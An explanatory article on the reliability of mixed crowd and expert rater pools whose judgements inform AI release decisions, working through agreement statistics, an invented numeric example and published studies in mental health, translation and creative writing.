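# How reliable are mixed pools of crowd and expert raters when their ratings decide whether an AI system is released?

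## Who rates AI outputs, and how ratings lead to a release decision

Human evaluation of an AI system means asking people to judge whether its answers are right, how good they are, or which of two is better. Developers need it because most of what a chatbot writes can't be checked against an answer key. They use some of the judgements to train models, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's preferences between outputs. They use others to measure a nearly finished system before deciding whether to deploy it. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list safety assurance among the aims of evaluation and note that developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. How much weight ratings deserve in that decision depends on who the raters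 are, how the developer combines their ratings, and whether the raters report what they think.

### Raters and rating tasks

Raters, whom researchers also call "annotators", "labelers" or "evaluators", include both crowd workers and experts. A crowd worker is a member of the public who signs up, usually through an online platform, and is paid by the task or the hour. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) hired crowd workers on the platform Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. An expert rater is someone the developer picks for training or professional experience in the subject. The term "expert" is broad. In job postings from Mercor, which recruits specialists for contract work on AI, Fortune (2026) found hourly rates from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance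 experts.

Developers also use their own staff and invited outsiders, some of whom form red teams that try to provoke the system into bad behaviour. Users provide ratings too, though they may not know it. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes turning on a new feature for about 0.1% of people and comparing their clicks and rate of abandoned queries with a control group's. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors knowingly vote between two models' answers.

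The line between crowd workers and experts is not always clear. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) took contractors from a public platform, kept those who agreed with the researchers' preferences in 85% of a set of test cases, and called them "super raters". This method selects people who judge as the researchers do, but who may not know the subject. Google's contractor GlobalLogic uses the same title for raters who were required to have a master's degree or a doctorate, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*.

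In most rating tasks, the rater accepts or rejects an output, scores it, or states a preference between two outputs. Menick and colleagues used more than one of these methods. Their raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quoted evidence supported it, then chose the answer they preferred, with ties allowed. The evaluation tool described in AWS's *Review a human-based model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock (console)* can record preferences on a five-point scale, so that a slight preference counts for less than a strong one.

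A preference rating shows which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good enough. Carro and colleagues warn that the order in which the rater sees the answers can also influence the choice. Accept-or-reject judgements lead more directly to a release decision, but that decision then depends on how the instructions define "accept". In the study by Menick and colleagues, an answer could be plausible and supported but still false if its source was wrong.

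Rater pools mix crowd workers and experts because crowd workers are cheaper and available in larger numbers, while experts know more. Fortune reports Mercor's claim that it pays $86 an hour on average. GlobalLogic workers told the Guardian that generalist raters started at $16 an hour and super raters at $21, according to a September 2025 article excerpted in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Google counted 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side comparisons in 2023, while GlobalLogic began its work for Google that year with 25 super raters, according to the same article. A layperson can tell whether an answer is clear, but may not notice that the tax rule in it is out of date. GlobalLogic's workforce is a mixed pool of generalists and super raters, with small groups of specialists among the super raters. Google describes its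 raters' work as one of many aggregated data points, which doesn't specify how much weight each group carries.

### From ratings to a release decision

A developer turns ratings into a release decision by choosing which items to rate, assigning raters to them, combining the ratings into a score, and comparing that score with a standard. Google describes a large-scale version of this process for its search engine. Raters compare results with and without a proposed change and say which they prefer and why. Google then runs a live experiment, after which experienced engineers and legal and privacy specialists review the data and decide whether to approve the launch. This process led to 4,781 launches in 2023.

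Google now uses the same rating process for AI outputs. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reports that Google tested AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, through its rating programme, side-by-side comparisons and red-teaming before launching them. Google has since added examples of AI Overviews to the raters' handbook, as Search Engine Roundtable noted in *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). In February 2026, Google (2026) told the British competition authority that this handbook, which has more than 180 pages, defines the standard of relevance that raters use to test changes.

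Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) has described one recent decision more openly. Since 2023 it has been building GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's published guidance. In its first public experiment, described in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), GDS surveyed users and had human experts assess a sample of answers for accuracy and completeness. GDS reports in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that nearly 70% of early users found the prototype useful, but testing in the same period exposed weaknesses in accuracy and safety. (OpenAI had similarly mixed results in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that users in tests liked but some expert testers had doubts about.) GDS settled on six criteria, including factual accuracy and completeness, and aimed for each revision to improve at least one without harming the others.

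GDS reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the accuracy score had risen from 76% to 90% by March 2026. Subject experts and automated tools together produced that figure, and the assessors passed an answer only if it met every standard for published government content. In a survey of people who had tried the chatbot in the GOV.UK app, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. Its pilots made GDS "confident to begin opening up access more widely", and in May it announced the release in *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

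Human ratings clearly informed this decision, which people made after looking at several numbers. But GDS named no score that the system had to reach, and it reported the users' verdict and the accuracy score separately. Its entry in the government's register of algorithms, *DSIT*, describes its manual evaluations as a source of performance estimates for internal communication.

A release rule replaces that last step with a formula. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, work out such a rule for an organisation that wants to send out some AI answers without review. The organisation fixes a tolerance α for the share of errors among the answers it releases, and experts mark a sample of those answers as acceptable or not. If the experts find B errors in R answers, the test statistic is

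P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B),

which is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate sat exactly at the tolerance. The organisation approves the policy only when this chance is small. With a tolerance of 5% and 95% confidence, a single candidate policy with no errors at all needs 59 marked answers, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Several candidate policies tested together need stronger evidence. In a trial on questions about financial reports, the share of tasks that the AI handled alone rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert judgements accumulated, with errors in about 1.2% of released answers. The rule governs single answers and not the launch of a whole system, and its guarantee is only as good as the experts' marks, which Cho and Sun take as the definition of quality.

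### An invented example

Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are sound and 30% are flawed. Experts accept 95% of the sound answers and 10% of the flawed ones. Crowd workers accept 90% of the sound answers but also 60% of the flawed ones. The developer has a pool of eight crowd workers and two experts, who each rate the same number of answers, and releases the model if the pool's mean acceptance rate is at least 75%. These figures are invented, and real groups may differ less, or in the other direction.

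The acceptance rates follow directly:

- crowd workers: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 81%
- experts: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5%
- the pool: 0.80 × 81% + 0.20 × 69.5% = 78.7%

The developer therefore releases the model, but it would have held the same model back if it had asked only experts. The decisions differ even though nobody lied or was careless.

If experts make up a share s of the pool, mean acceptance is (81 − 11.5s)%, which falls to 75% when s is about 0.52. In a pool of ten, going from five experts to six changes the verdict.

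| Experts among ten raters | Mean acceptance | Verdict | Lowest share of sound answers that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | release | 50.0% |
| 2 | 78.7% | release | 61.0% |
| 5 | 75.3% | release | 69.6% |
| 6 | 74.1% | hold back | 71.4% |
| 10 | 69.5% | hold back | 76.5% |

The last column keeps the raters' error rates fixed and varies the model's quality. With crowd workers alone, a model that is wrong half the time can pass a 75% bar, whereas with experts alone, a model needs more than three sound answers in four to pass. Choosing the mix of raters therefore also sets the quality standard, even if unintentionally. The experts' 69.5% also calls for a little caution, since it is close to the true 70% because two errors nearly cancel. Experts reject sound answers worth 3.5 percentage points and accept flawed answers worth 3.

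### Why a combined score can be wrong

Some of the error in any score is noise, which varies randomly from one rating to the next and averages out as ratings accumulate. If the invented pool supplied 100 ratings, each on a different answer, the score would have a standard error of about 4 points, and chance alone would push it below the bar roughly 15% of the time. With 1,000 ratings, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. Real surveys can be small enough for this to matter. GDS lists 45 survey responses for its app study, and 33 and 29 out of 45 round to the 73% and 64% it published. If those are the responses behind the figures, the 73% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

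Collecting more ratings does not reduce systematic differences, which are consistent gaps between raters or groups of raters. In the invented pool, going from 100 ratings to 1,000 only makes the developer more certain to release a model that experts would hold back. Averaging left much of the error in place in a study by Jain and colleagues, in which 475 crowd workers judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent and the sentences were equally difficult. Most of the shortfall probably comes from sentences that many raters misjudged in the same way. Some may come from mistakes in the "correct"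 labels, which were also made by human raters, though the researchers considered those raters to be of high quality. Agreement statistics help show how much raters differ, but they count shared mistakes as agreement.

Ratings can be noisy or differ systematically even when raters say what they think. Raters may also misreport their views, for either of two motives that are easy to confuse.

Effort-motivated misreporting occurs when raters submit ratings they don't believe, or submit ratings without forming a judgment, to save work or earn more. Paying by the task encourages this because raters earn the same whether or not they read the answer. Time pressure may add to it. Revature's job advertisement for raters, *Entry Level Super Rater*, states that all activity is timed. Raters who hurry but still try to judge the answer may add noise, but they are not misreporting.

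Outcome-motivated misreporting means giving an insincere rating to change the release decision. Raters who care about that decision are not hard to find. In the setting that Cho and Sun study, the AI would take over the tasks of the experts who rate its answers. GlobalLogic's raters told Wired, in a report that Slashdot quotes, that they increasingly feared they were being set up to replace themselves. Neither source shows that anyone misreported a rating for this reason, only that raters had a stake in the outcome. Such a stake could bias ratings in either direction. A worker who fears for their job has a reason to reject sound answers, while an in-house tester who wants the product released has a reason to accept flawed ones.

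The ratings alone may not show why a rater accepted every answer. A crowd worker who accepts them all without reading gives the same ratings as a tester who accepts them all to secure the launch. A bonus for careful work might get the crowd worker to read the answers, but it would do little to change the tester's ratings, because the tester already reads them.

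## Measuring disagreement between raters

A developer can find out how much a score depends on who gave it by having several people rate the same answers and seeing how often they differ. Four common statistics for this are percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC). They can give very different figures for the same ratings because each defines disagreement differently.

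### What the statistics count

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two raters label identically. Two people who accept almost everything will score high on it even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, p_e, is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall acceptance rates but assigned their ratings at random. If one accepts a share a of the answers and the other a share b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement.

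If raters' errors in the invented example are independent given whether an answer is sound or flawed, two crowd workers agree on 82% of sound answers (0.90² + 0.10²) and 52% of flawed ones (0.60² + 0.40²), or 73.0% overall. Each accepts 81% of all answers, so they would agree on 69.2% by chance (0.81² + 0.19²). Kappa is therefore (73.0 − 69.2) / (100 − 69.2), or 0.12.

| Pair of raters | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
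|---|---|---|---|
| two crowd workers | 73.0% | 69.2% | 0.12 |
| a crowd worker and an expert | 72.8% | 62.1% | 0.28 |
| two experts | 88.0% | 57.6% | 0.72 |

Raw agreement is 73% both between two crowd workers and between a crowd worker and an expert. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is low for two crowd workers because they agree barely more often than two people who each accept 81% of answers at random, who would agree about 69% of the time.

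Kappa can also change when the raters' error rates stay the same. Suppose the developer improves the model until 90% of its answers are sound. The experts' raw agreement rises slightly, to just under 90%, but their kappa falls from 0.72 to 0.56 because the agreement expected by chance rises more. A developer who compares kappa across model versions could wrongly conclude that the raters had become less reliable.

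Crowd workers' mistakes are probably not fully independent, and shared mistakes can raise kappa without making the ratings more accurate. Suppose that 60% of the flawed answers are persuasive enough to fool every crowd worker, and the other 40% fool none. Each crowd worker still rates 75% of answers correctly, but two crowd workers now agree on 87.4% of them, and kappa rises from 0.12 to 0.59. The fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues probably shared mistakes in this way. High agreement between crowd workers is weak evidence that they are right unless someone has checked their ratings against a better standard.

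Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to scales with more than two points:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole data set, regardless of item or rater. On a numerical scale, disagreement is usually the squared difference between the ratings, so a 1 and a 5 count as sixteen times the disagreement of a 4 and a 5.

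Differences in strictness lower alpha sharply. If one rater gives every item a 4 and another gives every item a 2, their ratings of the same item always differ, but two ratings picked at random differ half the time. Alpha is then close to −1. Researchers often describe a negative alpha as "worse than chance", but it can occur even when the raters don't rank items in opposite orders.

The ICC splits the variance of the ratings into its sources:

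ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_residual)

V_items is the variance from real differences between items, V_raters is the variance from differences in raters' average strictness, and V_residual is all other variance, including noise and a rater's unusual reaction to a particular item. This version measures absolute agreement. A second version omits V_raters and measures consistency, so it stays high if one rater scores everything two points lower than the others but spaces the items the same way.

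Averaging k raters divides V_raters and V_residual by k, which raises the ICC. In the invented example, the ICC equals kappa within each group, 0.12 for crowd workers and 0.72 for experts, because raters in the same group are equally strict. The average of 18 crowd workers reaches an ICC of 0.72, the same as a single expert. But averaging doesn't make the crowd workers stricter, and the developer still releases the model. A high ICC means that the ratings separate one answer from another, but their average can still be too high or too low.

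### Agreement within and between groups

If all ten raters in the invented pool rate the same answers, they form 45 pairs: 28 of two crowd workers, 16 of a crowd worker and an expert, and one of two experts. Alpha for the pool is about 0.20. This figure mostly reflects how many of each the developer hired, and doesn't describe either group. With five crowd workers and five experts, alpha rises to 0.36 even though nobody rates differently.

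A better report gives agreement within each group and agreement between the groups separately. In 2021, Ka Wong, Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo proposed a statistic for agreement between groups, called cross-replication reliability. It has the same form as alpha, but each pair consists of one rating from each group. Dividing it by the geometric mean of the two within-group figures corrects for noisy raters, who can't agree closely with anyone. In the example, the cross-group figure is 0.28, and the corrected figure is 0.28 / √(0.12 × 0.72), or about 0.95.

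The agreement figure of 0.95 counts in the crowd workers' favour, but it also shows that the statistic can be high even when the two groups reach opposite verdicts on the model. It is high because both groups respond to whether the answer is sound, though crowd workers respond more weakly. A developer with a fixed release threshold therefore needs each group's acceptance rate alongside the agreement figures.

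Raters in real studies can also agree on order while differing in level. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two industry experts and two doctoral researchers scored product proposals by 148 student teams, most of which had some access to a language model. Alpha for the overall creativity score was 0.03, which would normally be grounds for rejecting the ratings. But the raters' scores for the teams correlated at between 0.35 and 0.55, so they ranked the teams in a moderately similar order. They differed widely in strictness, with average scores ranging from 3.05 for the harshest rater to 5.36 for the most lenient. Both of those raters were industry experts, so knowing that a rater was an expert would not have predicted how strict they were.

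In the variance components that Huang and colleagues report, differences in raters' strictness account for about 54% of the variance that remains after allowing for the experimental condition and the task. Differences between teams and their proposals account for about 15%, and the residual for 31%. From these figures, the average of all four raters' scores has an ICC of roughly 0.65 for consistency but only 0.40 for absolute agreement.

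The release rule determines which of those two matters. When the same raters score two versions of a system, as in the side-by-side tests that Google runs on its search engine, a strict rater is strict with both, so the difference in strictness cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when the developer compares a score with a fixed threshold. The rise in accuracy that GDS reported for GOV.UK Chat reflects an improvement in the chatbot only to the extent that the assessors stayed equally strict.

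The ratings also showed some sign of a divide between the two kinds of rater. Correlations were 0.53 and 0.55 between raters of the same kind and 0.35 to 0.46 between raters of different kinds. With only two raters of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it affected the results. Using all four raters' scores, teams that had the model from the start scored significantly higher than teams without it. Using only the two doctoral researchers' scores, the effect was smaller and no longer significant.

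Huang and colleagues also had ten language models score the proposals. The models agreed well with each other, and their average correlated at 0.61 with the human average. But the models' scores did not reproduce one of the study's main findings, that human raters scored teams that had the model early 0.59 standard deviations above teams that had it late. In the language models' scores, the difference was −0.08. A panel can be internally consistent and correlate fairly well with another panel overall, yet disagree with it on the comparison a decision depends on.

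### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Hiring experts is the usual remedy for disagreement among crowd workers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how well experts agree in mental health, where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote prompts at three levels of clinical severity and three of directness, and collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. Each then rated every response alone, without knowing which model wrote it, on eight five-point scales such as correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm.

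The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223–0.556. Alpha was highest for active listening, at 0.209, and lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", at −0.203. That scale covers how clearly the response explains the model's limits and tells the user when to seek professional help.

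Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but in their table disagreement was marginally highest for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. Ratings in that category differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal ideation, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest. So disagreement was greater on the more dangerous subjects, but only by about 0.14 points. The difference between suicidal ideation and ADHD has a p-value of 0.022, which overstates the evidence for a difference if the researchers picked the two categories after seeing the results.

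In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first considered whether a response could hurt someone. B worried about responses so cold that the user would close the chat and never try again. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which the model can't see. On the boundaries scale, C gave high marks only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response wasn't presented as therapy and suggested professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 and averaged 2.13, while A averaged 3.82. If the bar were an average of 3 on this scale, the set of responses would pass on A's ratings alone but fail on C's.

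Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, with each psychiatrist applying a coherent clinical philosophy, and that more training or discussion would therefore only produce false consensus. The evidence that the differences were systematic is strong, but the evidence that they were principled is much weaker. Psychiatrist A scored higher than Psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, and random error doesn't produce a pattern like that.

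The main difficulty is that there is only one psychiatrist for each philosophy. A, B and C also differ in specialty, in years of practice (4, 13 and 8) and presumably in how readily they use the ends of a scale. Any of these differences could produce the gaps in their ratings. To attribute the gaps to philosophy, researchers would need to find that psychiatrists who share a philosophy agree more with each other than with the rest, which requires several psychiatrists of each philosophy. Each psychiatrist would also need to rate some responses twice, to show how consistent their own ratings are and so how much of the disagreement is noise. The interviews don't settle whether philosophy explains the gaps, since people can usually give a coherent account of ratings they have already made. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the lack of repeat ratings and call their result an existence proof that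 needs replication.

Some of the statistics have simpler explanations than the ones given for them. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A had given a 4, but also to 92% of all responses, so A's rating made almost no difference. The negative alpha is consistent with a large gap in strictness and one rater who hardly varied, and it doesn't show that C gave lower ratings to the responses A rated higher.

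The rubric may have caused part of the disagreement. It assigns a 2 to a response that has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 to one that has a "clear role statement" and recommends professional care when warranted. A response that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have based their rating on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. They may well disagree about what an AI should disclose, but a clearer rubric could have specified which view to apply.

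There is also a problem with the two harm scales. C gave the highest average scores of the three raters, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw more danger than the others, consistent with C's low marks elsewhere. But their rubric reserves 5 for a response with no foreseeable harm, so by the rubric C saw the least danger. Either C was lenient about harm and strict about quality, and so not uniformly demanding, or someone read the scale backwards, which is measurement error. If most responses did score near the top for safety, that alone would lower the ICC, because there would be little real variance between responses.

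If a developer averages the ratings of three such experts and compares the result with a release threshold, the verdict depends on which three they hired, regardless of whether the experts disagree because of philosophy, habit or a bad rubric. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can fix a bad rubric, but if the experts' values really differ, someone has to decide whose standard the system should meet.

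### Answers with more than one defensible rating

The gap in the boundaries scale is an example of what Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call rating indeterminacy. This occurs when a single rater who reads the instructions carefully can see a case for more than one rating. It arises when the item lacks context, such as who is speaking to whom, or when the instructions leave a term like "toxic" undefined. Most rating tasks use a forced choice, so the rater must pick one option even if two seem right.

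Guerdan and colleagues model the information lost when raters must choose a single option. In their model, each rater has a response set, which contains every option they consider reasonable, and a forced choice makes them pick one member of that set with some probability. Suppose 40% of raters think a comment can only be toxic, 30% think it can only be harmless, and 30% think either label is fair and choose between them at random. The recorded result is 55% toxic and 45% harmless. A pool in which 55% are sure the comment is toxic and 45% are sure it isn't would give the same result. But 70% of the first pool consider "toxic" a reasonable label, compared with 55% of the second. A filter that blocks anything at least 60% of people could reasonably call toxic should therefore block the comment in the first case but not the second, and forced-choice ratings can't distinguish the two. Guerdan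 and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task gives raters an option for every possible set, such as a "maybe" that they must use whenever yes and no are both reasonable.

Forced choice can therefore create disagreement in a mixed pool. A crowd worker and an expert may both see that an answer is right on one reading of the question and wrong on another. If crowd workers tend to give the benefit of the doubt and experts don't, their ratings will differ systematically even though they understand the answer the same way. This would lower kappa just as a real difference in judgement would.

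Guerdan and colleagues used eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks and tested which judge best matched human raters. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when they compared forced choices. Mistral Small ranked second from last on forced choices but first on response sets, where Claude's decisions to allow or block a comment were 30% less consistent with those of humans.

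These figures depend on simulated human response sets, because the researchers collected real ones only from the language models. They simulated the human sets by varying how often a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, across the range they had estimated for the models. The size of the effect therefore depends on how often real raters see two defensible answers, which is still unknown. Even so, the error is cheap to reduce. In the simulations, paired ratings in both formats for 100 items were enough to correct most of it. Adding a defined "maybe" option costs nothing, and Menick and colleagues did something similar when they let raters declare a tie. Asking for full response sets costs the developer more because it takes raters more effort.

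### More answers or more raters for each answer

A developer with a budget for 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 answers, or ten for each of 100. Researchers commonly use three to five raters per item. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology that questions this practice. The researchers simulated human ratings from five real data sets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness, made one model slightly worse than another, and checked which combinations of items and raters would reveal the difference. About 1,000 ratings were often enough. Capturing the spread of opinion generally required more than ten raters per item, but for accuracy against the majority vote, more items with few raters each worked better.

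In the invented example, 1,000 crowd ratings estimate the mean acceptance rate with a standard error of 1.2 points if each rating is of a different answer, and 1.8 points if 100 answers get ten ratings each. For experts, rating the same answers repeatedly raises the standard error much more, from 1.5 points to 4.0, because a second expert mostly repeats the first. If a release rule uses only the average, the developer should therefore spread the ratings over as many answers as possible. Extra ratings of the same answer are useful when the developer needs to judge that answer or wants to know how divided people are about it.

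That arithmetic treats every rating as coming from a different person. In practice the same people rate many items and bring the same habits to each. If individual crowd workers' acceptance rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average acceptance rate of a pool of ten has a standard error of about 3 points from this variation alone, however many answers they rate.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring raters' individual habits by resampling real ratings in two ways. In one, they drew new raters for every item, which breaks up each person's habits. In the other, they kept each person's ratings together across items. Both times, they compared a simulated model that matched the human raters with a copy that had a fixed share of its responses scrambled, and looked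 for the smallest number of ratings that would separate the two at p < 0.05. One of their data sets, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all rated for safety. The toxicity data contain social media comments in batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch.

| Data set and measure | Share scrambled | Ratings needed, habits ignored | Ratings needed, habits kept |
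|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, spread of opinion | 30% | 1,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| DICES, spread of opinion | 20% | 1,000 (80 per item) | 2,500 (100 per item) |
| DICES, majority vote | 20% | 25,000 (20 per item) | not reached at 50,000 |
| Toxicity, spread of opinion | 30% | 500 (9 per item) | 1,000 (20 per item) |
| Toxicity, majority vote | 30% | 500 (1 per item) | 2,500 (1 per item) |

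Treating ratings as independent can therefore make a result appear significant with only a fifth of the ratings needed. Pandita and colleagues' advice to use more raters per item is broader than their evidence supports. On the toxicity data, a single rating per item was best for the majority vote in both versions. With 100 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations. Ten may be enough to detect that someone has scrambled 30% of a model's responses throughout, but they would almost certainly miss a dangerous failure that occurs in one conversation out of a hundred. Pandita and colleagues also list as a limitation that their simulations had to draw the same raters repeatedly to imitate pools larger than those in the data.

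A developer who collects only one rating per answer can't compute any of the agreement statistics. A compromise is to spend most of the budget on single ratings and reserve some for overlap. With 1,000 ratings, the developer could collect 800 on different answers and use the other 200 to have two crowd workers and two experts each rate the same 50. Fifty answers would give only rough estimates, probably good enough to tell a kappa of 0.12 from one of 0.72 but not 0.72 from 0.60. They would also show how often crowd workers accept an answer that both experts reject, which in the invented example is the difference that decides the release.

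## Controlled comparisons of crowd workers and experts

When a crowd worker accepts an answer that an expert rejects, the expert may have noticed a mistake, in which case the crowd worker's rating is wrong and the developer should discount it. Or the two may want different things from an answer, in which case neither is wrong and the developer has to decide whose preferences the system should satisfy. To distinguish these cases, a study needs to have both groups judge the same outputs and to check those outputs independently of both.

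The invented example allows such a check because it specifies which answers are flawed. If errors are independent, a crowd worker and an expert who rate the same answer disagree 27% of the time. In most disagreements, the crowd worker accepts the answer and the expert rejects it, and 84% of those answers are flawed. When the expert accepts and the crowd worker rejects, 85% of the answers are sound, so the expert is right in about five disagreements out of six. A developer who checks a sample of real disagreements should look for a similarly lopsided result before concluding that the experts are more accurate.

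### Translation

Translators can usually point to a mistake and explain it, which makes translation a good test of whether experts notice more than crowd workers do. In 2020, WMT, an annual conference that ranks machine translation systems, used crowd workers to rate translations into English and a mix of researchers and translators to rate translations out of English. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) had new raters judge some of that year's entries again.

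Freitag and colleagues took 1,418 English segments translated into German and 2,000 Chinese segments translated into English, with ten translations of each, including a few by humans. Crowd workers scored every segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale. Six other professionals marked individual errors and gave each a type and a severity. The penalty was usually 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and 25 for a segment too garbled to annotate. Freitag and colleagues used this last method, a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), as the standard for judging the other ratings.

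| English to German | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Heavily paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers' average ratings span less than half a point, while the professionals' span almost two points. If release required an average of 4.5, the crowd workers would pass all twenty translations in the two language pairs, and the professionals would pass two, both of them human translations.

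Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd ratings, as WMT collected them, correlated weakly with the error annotations and ranked systems differently. But their published averages show closer agreement for English to German than for Chinese to English. Ten translations form 45 pairs, and guessing would put about half of the pairs in the same order as the error annotations. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers who used the 0–6 scale matched that order for only 27 pairs and ranked one of the human translations below five machine systems. For English to German, they matched it for 41, compared with 44 for professionals on the same scale.

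WMT's own raters for English to German, the researchers and translators, got only 29 right, so better qualifications evidently weren't enough. WMT had collected fewer than one rating for every two segments and had rated different documents for different systems, so the choice of documents could raise or lower a system's score. The design probably caused some of the weakness that people attributed to the raters.

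The paraphrased translation is the best evidence that the professionals were more accurate. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as heavily as they could while keeping its meaning. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate. The scale measured whether the translation preserved the meaning, so marking this one down looks like a mistake rather than a preference.

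The raters didn't know that some of the translations came from skilled humans, which provides an independent check on their ratings. This check is becoming less useful as machines improve, because a rater who prefers the machine's version may now be right. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

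WMT has since moved to professional annotators. In 2025 they rated systems in half of the 30 language pairs, mostly with Error Span Annotation, in which raters highlight errors without classifying them and then give a score. The organisers chose subjects, such as news and social media, that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge. The raters' expertise was in language, so their scores don't show whether a system can translate specialist text such as a drug label. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would rate every system in the 2026 campaign, with no automatic preselection, and that a new "contrastive" protocol was in preparation. The automatic scores had given good reason for caution in 2025, when one system came first in all but one of the automatic rankings but human raters placed it considerably lower.

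Professional translators also miss many errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to correct completed error annotations. When reviewing their own annotations, they marked 30% more errors for Chinese to English and 41% more for English to German. When reviewing a colleague's, they marked 59% and 55% more. A single pass by an expert is therefore an unreliable ground truth, especially for showing that an output has no errors.

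Riley and colleagues had no answer key, so they tested whether the second pass brought separate raters closer together, and found that it did. For English to German, two professionals working alone agreed on how to order a pair of translations about 57% of the time. Agreement rose to about 65% when both sets of ratings had gone through a second pass. This is good evidence that the second pass removed careless errors, though professionals with similar training could still share a mistake.

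### Creative writing

Raters judging literary quality can't look for a clear error such as a mistranslated word. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, paid 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including twenty sample passages by the author being imitated. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated crowd workers from Prolific then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own work.

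On writing quality, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, choosing the AI passage only about 27% of the time (odds ratio 0.13). The general readers slightly preferred the AI passages, choosing them about 57% of the time (odds ratio 1.82). The percentages follow from how the odds ratios are defined. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI passage by the odds of choosing a human one. In a choice between two passages, one is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage.

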